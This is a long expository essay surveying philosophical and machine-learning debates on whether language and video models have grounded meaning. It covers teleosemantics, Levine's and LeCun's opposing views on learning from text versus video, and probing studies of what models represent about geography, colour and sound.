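The woman may have done the naming, since she described the cup and accepted the name, while the model only supplied a string of letters. This explanation is weaker when people are less involved. A software agent might sort through ten thousand telescope images overnight, name the odd objects it finds, and use those names in notes that nobody reads until morning. It would be strange if the names referred to nothing until somebody read the notes.

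Lederman and Mahowald point out that new names would be easy to explain if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. Interpretationist philosophers could accept that models have them. On their view, a system has such attitudes if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well, and this requires neither consciousness nor much intelligence. A model that named things in this way would be more like a librarian than a library, because its new names would not owe their reference to human text, even if its old words did.

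### Conceptual role without reference

In both the chain-of-speakers and library arguments, a model has to inherit reference to have meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill dropped that requirement in their 2022 paper *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They argue that meaning arises from conceptual role and that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning.

Meaning seems to involve more than reference. "Unicorn" has a meaning but refers to nothing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but someone who doesn't know this can believe something about one and not the other. For some words, relations to other words may make up nearly all of the meaning. Once a learner knows that seven follows six, is the sum of three and four, and is divisible only by one and itself, it's hard to say what else it needs to know about seven. "Cup" is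 different, because somebody could know all its relations to "saucer" and "spill" and still not know which objects are cups.

Human text can pass on these roles because people write about red as close to orange and far from green, and a network can predict their sentences better if its internal states have similar relations. Since conceptual role lies in those relations, Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers can't tell whether a model has meaning from its training data and objective, and have to examine its states. This undercuts the argument that a system trained on tokens could only have thoughts about tokens. It also means that inheritance isn't guaranteed, because a model might write well about cups even if its states relate to each other quite differently from a human's.

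Swapping bears and cups doesn't change any of these roles, but Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they don't claim that the models have reference. They therefore disagree with Bender and Koller partly about how much of meaning can exist without reference.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that if models have any grounding, it arises because people's use of words to refer to things has left traces in how those words relate to each other, which training can turn into stable numerical relations inside the model. For example, people mention cups near saucers partly because cups sit on saucers. This would explain why the relations in a model fit the world as well as they do. But it rules out the swapped interpretation only if the origin of those relations helps determine what they are about.

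### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that origin does count. They draw on teleosemantics, a family of theories which hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. "Function" has its biological sense here. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but pumping is its function because past hearts helped their owners survive by pumping. Similarly, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for that. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents. These theories therefore allow for error, which a mere correlation, such as the one between smoke and fire, does not.

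What a signal represents depends on how its receivers use it. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau gives the example of monkeys that run up trees when they hear the leopard alarm, look up when they hear the eagle alarm, and look down when they hear the snake alarm. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkey survive.

On this account, an internal state of a language model has grounded meaning only if it meets two conditions. It must be causally connected to something in the world in a way that carries information about it, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

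Coelho Mollo and Millière think models easily meet the causal condition. People who encounter cups write about them, so patterns in text depend partly on what cups are like. Even word order can follow the order of events, as in "veni, vidi, vici", where Caesar came before he saw and saw before he conquered. The model's connection to cups is indirect, but most people have also only learned about enriched uranium from others, and their thoughts are still about uranium.

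The selection condition is harder to meet, since the training objective rewards a model for producing the right text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the case is clearer for fine-tuning than for pre-training. In fine-tuning, human raters usually judge a chatbot's answers, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Developers ask the raters to favour factual accuracy, among other things, and whether an answer about uranium is accurate depends on uranium. If an internal state survives this tuning because it carries information that helps the model answer accurately, then carrying that information is its function. The model may still hallucinate, because a state can sometimes fail to perform its function.

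The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning contributes relatively little to what makes these models impressive, and that it would be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether they represent anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether it represents anything are separate matters. Some simple animals have states that are about the world, and a complex system might produce impressive results without any such states.

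Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument for pre-training is more tentative. It starts from the fact that descriptions far outnumber situations. Suppose each of three cups can be full or empty, giving eight arrangements, and people can describe each arrangement in a thousand ways. A network that memorised what usually follows each description would need 8,000 entries. A network that first worked out which arrangement the text described would need only eight, plus a way of interpreting the descriptions. They argue that this favours internal states that track the situation the text describes.

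Proponents' main evidence is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, without being given the rules or shown a board. Researchers found directions in its activations that encoded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. They also showed that the network uses this information to predict moves. When they edited the activations to switch a square from the opponent's piece to the current player's, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

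Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case, with fixed pieces and strict rules. Othello also differs from ordinary text because the moves in a transcript fully determine the board, so in every legal game a state that tracks the board also tracks a feature of the transcript. Ordinary text often doesn't match the world, for instance when someone writes that an empty cup is full. Next-token training then rewards the model for predicting the false sentence. If success during training determines what a state represents, as a useful response does for the monkeys' calls, this suggests that the state represents how the text continues. Tracking real cups may still help prediction on average, but only to the extent that writers describe them correctly, as they usually do.

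Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model could acquire such functions temporarily while it processes a prompt. Suppose a prompt pairs colour words with numerical colour codes and ends with a request for the code for "cyan". The correct answer depends on something beyond word patterns, and the model may search internally for activations that fit the task. This seems the weakest part of their case, because the model's parameters don't change and it gets no feedback on its answer.

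Their emphasis on history has the odd consequence that networks with identical parameters can differ in grounding. They imagine an untrained network whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a trained chatbot. It would give the same answers, but on their view its states wouldn't be about anything, because no training had selected them. A network that reached those same parameters through pre-training alone would have only the grounding that pre-training can provide. No probe or behavioural test could tell these networks apart.

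### Borrowed contact with the world

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, grants that training is a kind of selection and that the world is among the distant causes of a model's weights, but he still considers the vector grounding problem unsolved. He argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals such as frogs. A frog whose fly detector fires at shadows goes hungry, so it suffers from the detector's mistakes. In his view, a language model does not suffer from its mistakes in this way. Its training selects for adequate text, and when a rater marks an answer as false, she relies on her own contact with the world, while the model receives only a number. Cojocariu concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from the raters.

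*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, similarly concludes that states in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards human beliefs. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that a language model directly represents a class of appropriate text, which its makers construct, rather than the world.

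The difference between the raters' beliefs and the facts matters most when the raters are wrong. If they all believed that the Great Wall of China was visible from the Moon, tuning would reward the model for agreeing with them. When the raters are right, a state that matches their beliefs also matches the facts, and it's hard to say which of the two it represents. The same difficulty arises with the frog, whose detector responds to flies and also to small dark things that move. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to worry about this kind of indeterminacy in a scientific theory of representation. That may be reasonable, but they and their critics disagree about whether the model's states represent beliefs or facts.

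Some training doesn't use raters' opinions. For example, developers can reward a model when its code passes tests, and passing depends on what the code does when it runs. Cojocariu's point about borrowing seems weaker for this kind of training, although the training connects the model to programs, not to physical objects such as cups.

Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. When a fly leaves the frog's view, the frog's detector stops firing, so the fly controls the detector's state from moment to moment. Past fires helped cause the text that shaped a model's weights, but no fire controls the model's states in that way. He imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained language model to Mars. Their language adapts to weaker gravity and deadly conditions outdoors, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth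 carried to Mars.

The Mars example shows that the model is out of date for Mars, but not that its words lack reference. A grandmother on Earth might send the settlers the same bad advice, and her words would still refer to the same things as before. Coupling is also a demanding standard for reference, since people can refer to Aristotle even though nobody alive is coupled to him.

Cojocariu would probably answer that people connect such names to their own encounters with other things, and a model has had no encounters. On his account, a child's encounters with dogs, including how they felt and why they mattered to her, form a pattern that the word "dog" later joins. He holds that learning can't start with the word. His conclusion depends more on this theory of how meaning develops than on the comparison with the frog, so someone who rejects the theory has much less reason to accept the rest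 of his argument.

### Solved or circumvented

In a December 2025 paper, Luciano Floridi and colleagues argue that language models don't solve the symbol grounding problem but circumvent it by using content that people have already grounded. The paper uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them. On their view, a model that writes true sentences about cups is a bit like a student who gets the right answers by copying from someone who did the sums.

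The comparison fits a library well. It also fits much of the argument from chains of use, in which a word's reference depends on what people did before the model existed. Coelho Mollo and Millière would resist it, because they distinguish how a state got its meaning from whether it has any. Most people rely on others for their thoughts about uranium, but those thoughts are about uranium even if no one interprets them.

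The two sides disagree about what would happen if everyone who could read a model's output disappeared while the computers kept running. If the model's states represent things only because people interpret them, they would stop representing anything, and it is fair to say that the model "circumvented" the grounding problem. If training gave those states functions of their own, they would still represent whatever they did before, and the model has solved the problem, though with a great deal of help from the people who supplied the training data.

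### What remains for a model without words

A vision-only model has no words to inherit. If it has an internal state for cups, that state isn't a use of the word "cup", so it can't belong to a chain of speakers. It also can't derive meaning from a written original, because there wasn't one. A video is a kind of copy, but it records light from the cup, which a security camera can do in an empty room without anyone referring to the cup.

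A vision-only model's internal states could still have conceptual roles, because these consist of relations among states, which needn't represent words. The model's state for cups could be related to its states for pouring, tipping and breaking much as those concepts are related in a person's mind. But the model would have to learn these relations from video, without human language to copy them from, so only experiments can show whether they resemble ours.

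Teleosemantics doesn't require words either. Video easily meets the causal condition, through a shorter causal chain than text. Whether it meets the selection condition is less certain. In their 2026 summary of the argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model with pixel input still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in pixel space. They doubt that CLIP has one, because its training rewards it only for matching images with captions. Their clearest case is fine-tuning for factual accuracy, which doesn't apply to a vision-only model because it produces no sentences for raters to judge. The case for such a model would have to rest on their more tentative argument from prediction.

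That argument may work better for video than for text. When a cup passes behind a teapot, a network that tracks the cup can predict where it will reappear. There are far more possible videos of a moving cup than paths it could take. Writers can also make false claims about the cup, which isn't a problem with ordinary recordings, though people do edit and animate videos.

The training objective also matters. Frame prediction compares the model's output with the actual next frames. V-JEPA 2 is instead trained to match the output of a slowly updated version of itself. That version does process the real clip, although matching its output may seem even further from the world than predicting text.

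Cojocariu thinks a camera wouldn't help, because grounding requires a series of encounters from one place in the world, with something at stake, and training on batches of clips doesn't provide that. A vision model connected to a live camera would pass his test of coupling, because its state would change when someone took the cup away, as the frog's does when the fly leaves, but the model would still have nothing at stake.

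Even if such a model's states are about things in the world, those things may not be ones people have words for. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the content of AI systems' states may be partly or fully alien, because the categories that matter for prediction may differ from human ones. For example, a vision-only model might have a state for pale, rigid, curved things that tip over. That state would respond to many cups without being about cups.

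## Two opposed views of what raw video can teach

A vision-only model has no human descriptions to copy, so any human-like concepts it acquires must come from the recordings themselves. Sergey Levine and Yann LeCun disagree about how much a model can learn this way. Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, suspects that language models got ahead by copying what people had already worked out, which a model can't do from raw video. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks text records too little of the world and that machines should learn mostly from video and other sensory data. Both have an interest in the outcome, since each helped found a company that builds on his approach (Physical Intelligence for Levine, AMI Labs for LeCun).

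### Copying what people worked out

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, Levine (2025) suggests that people learned how the world works and wrote down some of what they thought, and that language models may have copied the results without learning as people do. He calls this an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains", which yields a crude copy of how people think. His explanation is an alternative to the view that the mind may learn in much the same way as a language model, because next-token prediction is simple and produces abilities that resemble a person's. Physicists accept Hooke's law, on which a spring's pull grows in proportion to its stretch, on similar grounds, since it is simple and predicts well.

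A father who writes "I moved the cup because the baby was reaching for it" has already picked out a cup and a baby from everything in view, guessed what the baby wanted, and foreseen what would happen next. A language model that trains on his sentence receives the results of that work. It will predict such sentences better if its internal states come to play roughly the roles that his beliefs about babies and cups played, but it never has to learn how to get from light on the retina to "the baby wants the cup". A video model has to start from the light, and Levine thinks this difference explains why video prediction had not produced results like those of language models by June 2025.

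Copying in this sense includes combining things that people do separately, as well as repeating sentences. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine mentioned that a language model can write a recipe in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which dictionaries use almost entirely for the pronunciation of single words. The model's training data probably contains no such recipe.

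In the same interview, he explained more fully why video is hard. A camera pointed out of a window might show clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A learner trying to predict the whole scene could study how people behave in crowds, or the ice particles in the clouds. Someone could spend decades on the clouds and never get to the pedestrians. Writers have already chosen what a language model studies, since they mostly write about what people care about.

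Levine's hypothesis fits the order of events. Researchers thought of building intelligent systems by predicting video before they thought of using text, but text produced useful systems first. This is only one observation, though, and it has other possible explanations. Video takes more computing power to process, and LeCun blames the way most researchers have trained their video models. A better test would be whether language models are strongest where people have written a lot and weakest where people know how to do something but seldom describe it, such as tying a knot. Today's chat assistants complicate that test because developers also reward them for writing code that passes its tests, and abilities gained this way may not be copied from people.

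The hypothesis also leaves open the question of reference. It concerns where a language model's abilities come from, so someone could accept it and still deny that the model's copied beliefs about cups refer to cups.

### What writers record and cameras don't

LeCun accepts that words can express things that pictures can't. In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), Browning and LeCun asked what "Either Picasso or Twombly" would look like. A picture can show a painting by one or the other, but it can't show that somebody is unsure which. They describe language as very good at expressing discrete objects, their properties and the relations between them at a high level of abstraction. The table compares sentences about a kitchen with silent film of the same events.

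| What the text records | Sentence | What the film contains |
|---|---|---|
| A category | "The paper one is a cup too." | Two objects that differ in colour, outline and stiffness |
| A cause | "It broke because the cat pushed it." | A paw against the cup, then a fall, then pieces |
| A goal | "She was reaching for the sugar." | An arm moving towards a shelf with sugar, flour and salt on it |
| A negation | "There's no milk." | A fridge shelf with other things on it |
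| Something unobservable | "He promised to replace it." | Two people facing each other, one of them moving his lips |
| A step of reasoning | "The kettle's warm, so somebody's home." | A hand on a kettle, then a head turning |

A model could recover some of this from enough film. Cups usually stay where they are unless a paw touches them, which is evidence about causes. Arms that reach towards that shelf often come back with sugar, which is evidence about why people reach for it. Film of people also contains traces of human categories, because people drink from paper cups and china cups in the same way and put both under the tap. Developers of video models often choose footage of human activity, as Meta's researchers did for V-JEPA 2. Such footage gives a model some indirect access to how people categorize things, so Levine's contrast with text is less sharp here than for his view from the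 window.

Negation is harder to learn from video. A model that predicts a milk carton in the fridge might register an error when there isn't one, but the fridge also lacks many things that nobody mentions. "There's no milk" reflects what somebody wanted. Promises and steps of reasoning seem hardest, since most of what matters about them can't be seen. Film of a lecture might show a proof on a blackboard, but a vision-only model would have to learn to read it without anyone telling it what the marks mean.

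### Text as a thin record

LeCun's case rests on how much people leave out when they write. Browning and LeCun give the example "the box was in the pen", which is puzzling until the reader realises that the pen might be a playpen. The sentence itself carries very little information, and readers understand it because they already know about boxes, pens and toddlers. Writers rely on this knowledge, so they leave most of it unwritten.

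Browning and LeCun also argue that language is bad at conveying some kinds of knowledge, such as irregular shapes, the motion of objects, the workings of a complicated mechanism, or how to surf a wave. A musical score leaves out much of what is in a recording, and neither gives anyone the skill to play the piece. They grant that language models get some real understanding from text, but they call it shallow, like that of students who have picked up the jargon of a subject and little else. They conclude that a system trained on language alone will never come close to human intelligence, however long it trains.

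Some of their supporting evidence is out of date. They wrote that language models had the memory and attention span of about a paragraph, but by the time of Patel's interview, models could take in hundreds of thousands of tokens, often a whole codebase. But their main argument doesn't depend on memory. A model with a longer memory for text still can't learn how a wave feels under a surfboard if nobody has written it down.

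Tong and colleagues, who include LeCun, make a similar argument with the allegory Levine used for his title. Plato imagined prisoners in a cave who have only seen shadows on a wall. Tong and colleagues compare text to a description of those shadows, call it a lossy compression of reality, and place the visual world outside the cave. On Levine's hypothesis, human thinking casts the shadows that language models learn from. Both sides therefore treat text as a compressed record. LeCun worries about what people discarded, while Levine thinks people's choice of what to keep gave language models their advantage. The allegory somewhat overstates video's advantage, because a video frame is also a flat projection of solid objects, so it resembles a shadow more than a sentence does.

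In April 2026, LeCun told an audience that systems which handle language well are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He was milder in June, when he accepted that better language models could be one path forward, though "kind of a slow way", as Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports. He often points to machines that do not exist. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his remark that there are no domestic robots, and no machine that can do what a house cat can.

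"Completely helpless" is too strong. Physical Intelligence built its robots' control system on Gemma, an open language model from Google, and added a vision encoder and a module for movement. Levine told Patel that the robots can fold laundry and attempt to clean a kitchen they have never seen. He also said that models trained on text have common sense that no self-driving car had in 2009, such as knowing what may happen to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign. The robots also learned from images and recorded movements, so they don't show that text is enough, but they suggest that what a model learns from text can help a robot work in a kitchen.

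### What infants show

LeCun's best evidence that physical understanding doesn't need text comes from animals and infants, who can't read. Browning and LeCun mention crows, octopuses and primates. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun describes how infants learn about gravity. Most six-month-olds haven't yet learned that unsupported objects fall, but by ten months they have. In between, many repeatedly drop toys from their highchairs and watch them land. Once they have learned that objects fall, a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't.

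This is good evidence that some knowledge of physics doesn't require language. It's weaker evidence about what a vision-only model can learn, because the infants drop the toys themselves and have a sense of touch. Evolution has also shaped their brains, whereas a vision-only model usually starts from random parameters. And the evidence from animals covers only things that animals understand. A crow's skill with objects gives little reason to think that it could learn what a promise is by watching people.

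### The four-year-old's data

LeCun also compares the amount of data that a child sees with the amount of text that a language model reads. TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* gives the figures. A competitive language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, and a token takes up a little over three bytes, so

$$3\times 10^{13}\ \text{tokens} \times 3.3\ \text{bytes} \approx 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

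By the age of four, a child has been awake for roughly 15,000 hours, or a little over ten hours a day. If the eyes deliver 2 million bytes a second, then

$$15{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s} \times 2\times 10^{6}\ \text{bytes/s} \approx 1.1\times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

The two totals are about equal. According to The Next Web, LeCun estimates that reading the text would take a person about 400,000 years, which makes four years of looking around seem very efficient.

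One objection is that bytes don't measure information. An hour spent looking at a bedroom ceiling counts as 7.2 billion bytes, roughly the text of ten thousand novels, but nearly every second of it repeats the one before. Levine told Patel much the same about robot recordings, which take up an enormous number of bytes but probably contain comparatively little information because successive moments are so alike. Text is repetitive too, though surely less so than the view of a ceiling. If only one byte in a hundred of the child's data gave her new information, her total would drop to about $10^{12}$ bytes.

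LeCun accepts that video is redundant but says it is dense with information about how the world works. His reply is reasonable, because some redundancy is necessary for learning: a learner can't predict what comes next if every moment is independent of the last. But by that reasoning, the byte count doesn't measure how much there is to learn, so the match between the two totals means very little. The totals also don't measure the range of subjects in the data. A four-year-old has mostly seen the same few rooms and streets, while a web corpus covers enzymes, divorce law and the Punic Wars.

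LeCun's own figures support a more modest argument. At the same rate, ten months of waking life comes to about 3,100 hours, or $2.2\times 10^{13}$ bytes, and by then infants know that things fall. That's an overestimate if anything, since babies sleep more than four-year-olds. So an infant doesn't need a vast amount of visual input to learn about gravity. V-JEPA 2's training collection contains over a million hours of video, more than sixty times the waking life of a four-year-old, yet the model clearly falls short of a four-year-old's abilities. If machines are missing something, it must be something other than the amount of video, perhaps variety in the footage, a better learning method or the chance to act.

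### Why LeCun gave up on pixels

LeCun thinks the learning method is the problem because researchers asked their networks to predict the wrong thing. He told Manyika that he had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before language models took off, hoping that a system would learn from it that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently. He and Levine agree that learning from video turned out to be much harder than learning from text.

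With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a language model's forecast is a list of 100,000 probabilities, which is easy for a computer. A small video frame, 224 pixels square, has 150,528 colour values. If each can take 256 levels, the number of possible frames is

$$256^{150{,}528} \approx 10^{362{,}500}$$

and no network could list a probability for each of them.

A developer could instead train the network to output a single predicted frame and penalise the squared difference from the real one. The best output is then the average of all the frames that might have come next:

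$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}[x]$$

If a wobbling cup is equally likely to fall left or right, the frame with the lowest expected loss shows two half-transparent cups, one on each side, which never happens. In LeCun's example, a camera pans across a room, and the network produces a blur because it can't predict what will come into view.

Modern video generators that use diffusion or flow matching avoid the blur. They start from random noise and move step by step towards one possible frame, rather than listing probabilities or outputting the average. Different noise produces a different frame, so the cup falls left in some runs and right in others. LeCun explained diffusion to Manyika in similar terms. He objects that generators make up plausible details to fill in what they can't predict. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him as saying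 that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world".

That goes further than his argument supports. Making up details isn't a failure if the details are possible, and the intractable list of probabilities is a problem only for a network that has to write it out. A better argument against pixel prediction is that a network that must render every leaf has less capacity left to learn where the car behind the tree is going. Only experiments can show how wasteful this is. Tong and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on different visual inputs. The models trained on raw pixels generated worse images than those trained on features from pretrained encoders, but the gap was fairly narrow when the models answered questions about images. They concluded that learning directly from pixels was still promising. Their models also learned from text, so the result applies only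 loosely to a vision-only model.

### Predicting what can be predicted

LeCun's alternative is latent prediction, the method behind V-JEPA 2. He calls it JEPA, for "joint-embedding predictive architecture". The aim is to retain as much information about the video as possible, except what nobody could predict. When someone drops a bottle, the representation should include the fall and perhaps the splash, but needn't include the path of each droplet.

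LeCun compares this to what scientists do. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure of a gas to its volume and temperature, and it ignores the position and speed of every molecule. Some planets seem to move backwards across the sky at times, which was difficult to explain until astronomers treated the Earth as another planet orbiting the Sun. Then it became obvious that we sometimes overtake them. LeCun expects that a system with several levels of representation could predict further ahead. The lower levels would predict the next moment in detail, and the higher ones would drop more detail to predict later moments.

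LeCun and Levine both describe detail that swamps a learner, droplets in LeCun's case and clouds in Levine's, but they would filter it differently. LeCun's latent prediction favours what is predictable, which is often not what matters to people and so gets written down. In the father's kitchen, the second hand of the clock moves with perfect regularity, while it's hard to tell whether the baby will grab the cup. A training objective that rewards predictability encourages a network to represent the clock hand, though people in the room would be watching the baby.

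LeCun could reply that representing goals becomes useful as soon as the system has to predict more than a moment ahead. A network that represents what the baby wants can predict where the hand will go better than one that only follows the arm. This seems right, and it gives his approach a way to learn some concepts that aren't purely physical. More abstract concepts would be harder to learn this way. A promise to replace a cup might change nothing visible for a week, and most training clips last seconds or minutes. A system would have to connect a conversation with a parcel that arrives many days later, despite everything else that happened in between.

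The scientific comparison also has a weakness, because physicists did more than compress their observations to arrive at the gas law. They chose what to measure, did experiments, and argued with one another in words. The history of science therefore gives only limited reason to expect a network to find a similar abstraction by watching video.

### The embodied objection

In The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, agrees with part of each view but rejects the starting point of both. He argues that intelligence should develop through interaction with an environment, and that abilities such as language and vision should grow out of it.

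Like LeCun, Spiegel doubts that language models understand the physical world. He suspects that they have learned an enormous set of rules about how symbols behave. People reject the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because they know that fridges are bigger than apples. A system that had never seen either could reject it with a special grammar rule that allows "The apple is in the fridge" but not the reverse. The system would need such a rule for every combination that makes sense, and Spiegel thinks a large enough corpus makes that possible.

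A network might be able to memorise which pairs of objects fit together, but that would be laborious. With 10,000 nouns there are 100 million ordered pairs, whereas a network that stored a rough size for each noun would need only 10,000 numbers and could also handle pairs that weren't in its training data, such as a piano in a thimble. So training would often favour something closer to knowledge of sizes. Spiegel's evidence from games is stronger. Researchers found that Othello-GPT, the network that appears to track an Othello board, relied partly on rules that don't hold in every game. One such rule was that square B4 is empty if the move B4 doesn't appear before A4 in the transcript. Spiegel argues that a network won't learn a world model if something easier predicts just as well.

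That point also applies to video. A network could learn that things that slide behind a box usually come out on the other side, without any state that represents the hidden object. It would do well on ordinary footage but fail when somebody stopped the object behind the box. Still, by Spiegel's own definition, a world model predicts the next state of the physical world from its history, and a video model comes closer to this than a language model does.

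Spiegel shares Levine's view that language models copy human concepts, but he considers this a serious defect. People have spent hundreds of thousands of years refining their concepts, and the models train only on the latest versions. So they learn the products of human intelligence but not the ability to form new concepts from a few examples. Adding pictures doesn't help, in his view, if the training still rewards a model for copying. A vision-only model avoids this criticism because it has no human vocabulary to copy. But it only watches, so by Spiegel's standard it lacks the interaction from which concepts should arise.

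Levine and LeCun both accept some of this. Levine told Patel that someone who watches sport for a year before finding out that he has to play tennis will have learned less than someone who knew from the start. A robot with a job to do similarly has a reason to attend to some things and ignore others. LeCun defines the kind of world model he cares about most as one that predicts what will happen after a given action. He sees a model that only watches as a useful stage on the way to such a system.

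### What each view predicts for a model that only watches

LeCun says explicitly that children learn gravity and motion without labels, and that his group's video models can already flag physically impossible events. The other predictions in the table are inferences from the three positions, and some are fairly loose.

Testing video models for object permanence, the knowledge that things continue to exist when they are out of sight, doesn't distinguish Levine's view from LeCun's very well. Levine's hypothesis explains how language models got their abilities, so it would survive if a video model learned to keep track of hidden cups. A clear failure would be much stronger evidence against LeCun's view than a success would be against Levine's. Abstract concepts and reasoning are a better test, because Levine thinks language models acquired these by copying them from text. A vision-only model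 that acquired something like the concept of a promise, or worked through a problem in steps, would have done so without any text to copy.

The last row concerns whether researchers could describe the model's concepts in ordinary words. If Levine is right, this should be easier for a language model, because its concepts came from people who had words for them. The most useful distinctions a vision-only model learns might have no names.

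| | Levine: language models copied human thinking | LeCun: latent prediction from video | Spiegel: interaction comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Possible, since it helps prediction, but it competes with much irrelevant detail | Yes, from watching alone | Works in familiar scenes, breaks in unusual ones |
| Physical laws | Regularities such as falling, without the general laws people have written down | Yes, at the level of an infant's intuitive physics | Unreliable unless the model can test its own guesses |
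| Categories | Whatever groupings help prediction, which may cut across human ones | Considerable overlap with human ones where members of a category behave alike | Little overlap for things like cups, which people define by use |
| Abstract concepts | Few, because pixels lack the human versions | Physical ones first; social ones only if the model predicts far enough ahead | Few, because they depend on dealing with the world and other agents |
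| Reasoning | Little, with no written steps to copy | Some prediction; planning once the model can also represent actions | Little, without problems of its own to solve |
| Reading its concepts in human terms | Hard | Easier for objects and motion, uncertain for the rest | Hard, since its concepts wouldn't reflect human needs or actions |

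## How much of the perceivable world can be learned from text

Browning and LeCun think text leaves out most of what people learn by looking and touching. Researchers can partly measure how much it leaves out by comparing what language models have learned about colours, sounds and smells with what people report. If a text-only model places orange near pink and far from blue, it learned that arrangement from sentences such as "the sky went from orange to pink".

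### Reading information out of a network

One way to look for such an arrangement is to train a probe on the model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's states carry the locations of cities. She runs each city's name through the model and records the activations at one layer as a row in a matrix $X$. She puts the cities' latitudes and longitudes in a second matrix, $Y$. A linear probe is the set of weights $W$ that best turns one into the other:

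$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \lVert XW - Y\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in the predicted locations. The second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Fitting these weights doesn't change the language model. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) used the same formula to predict the activations of vision models from those of language models, and vice versa.

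A good fit to the cities in $X$ means little. If each city has 4,096 activations and there are only 50 cities, the probe can reproduce almost any coordinates, including random ones. Researchers therefore score the probe on cities they left out of the fitting. They can also shuffle the targets, so that Paris gets Lima's coordinates, to see how the method scores when the activations and coordinates are unrelated. In a check of this kind, He and colleagues found that averaging several captions of the same image improved their predictions, but the improvement disappeared when they shuffled which captions went with which images.

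A probe that passes these checks still doesn't show that the model uses the information. Suppose a network's states encode only that Bergen is Norwegian. A probe trained on other Norwegian cities can still estimate Bergen's latitude, because the probe has learned where Norway is, but the network may never use anything like a latitude to choose its next word. A better test of use is to edit the activations and see whether the output changes, as researchers did with Othello-GPT's representation of the board.

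In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the representations of colour words in BERT and similar text-trained models with CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. The two arrangements matched better than chance, and warm colours matched better than cool ones. Part of that difference seemed to come from how people use the words, for instance how often a colour word appears in set phrases like "red tape". So text preserves some of the structure of colour, though the way people use colour words distorts it.

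In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes on Meta's Llama 2 models to recover the coordinates of places around the world and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. More flexible probes did hardly any better, so the information was easy to read. When the researchers left every place in a given country or state out of the probe's training data, its errors grew. The probe often got those places roughly right relative to each other but put them in the wrong part of the map. This suggests that the model had learned some geography, and that the probe had learned from its training coordinates how to lay it out on a map.

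The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because newspapers mention neighbouring cities together. Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed in 2009 that a much simpler statistical analysis of newspaper text could roughly recover the positions of large US cities. Their finding supports the claim that text contains geographic information, but it also shows that a probe can find a map in a network even if the network doesn't use one to reason.

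### Judging sounds and colours from descriptions

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how similar two stimuli were and compared the answers with human judgements. They gave the models written specifications of the stimuli, such as the frequencies of two tones or the codes that web pages use for two colours. The six modalities were pitch, loudness, timbre, consonants, colour and taste. The first four all concern hearing, so the study covers only three senses and leaves out smell and touch.

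The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and 0.84 for colour, but only 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. Some of the lower scores may reflect disagreement among people. For consonants, the ratings from one half of the people correlated with those from the other half at only 0.63, so 0.57 is close to the highest score a model could be expected to reach.

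The models also reproduced some of the finer structure of human perception. People hear two notes an octave apart as especially alike, even though other pairs are closer in pitch, and the models' similarity ratings also jumped at exactly an octave (twelve semitones). When Marjieh and colleagues turned GPT-4's colour ratings into positions on a plane, the colours formed the colour wheel.

To test whether the models were looking up answers in memorised tables of notes and frequencies, the researchers shifted each tone by a tenth of a semitone, so that it no longer matched a standard note. GPT-4's correlation rose slightly, to 0.95. For colours, they replaced the codes with the nearest colour names. GPT-4 did about as well with the names (a correlation of 0.79) as when it was shown the actual colours (0.77).

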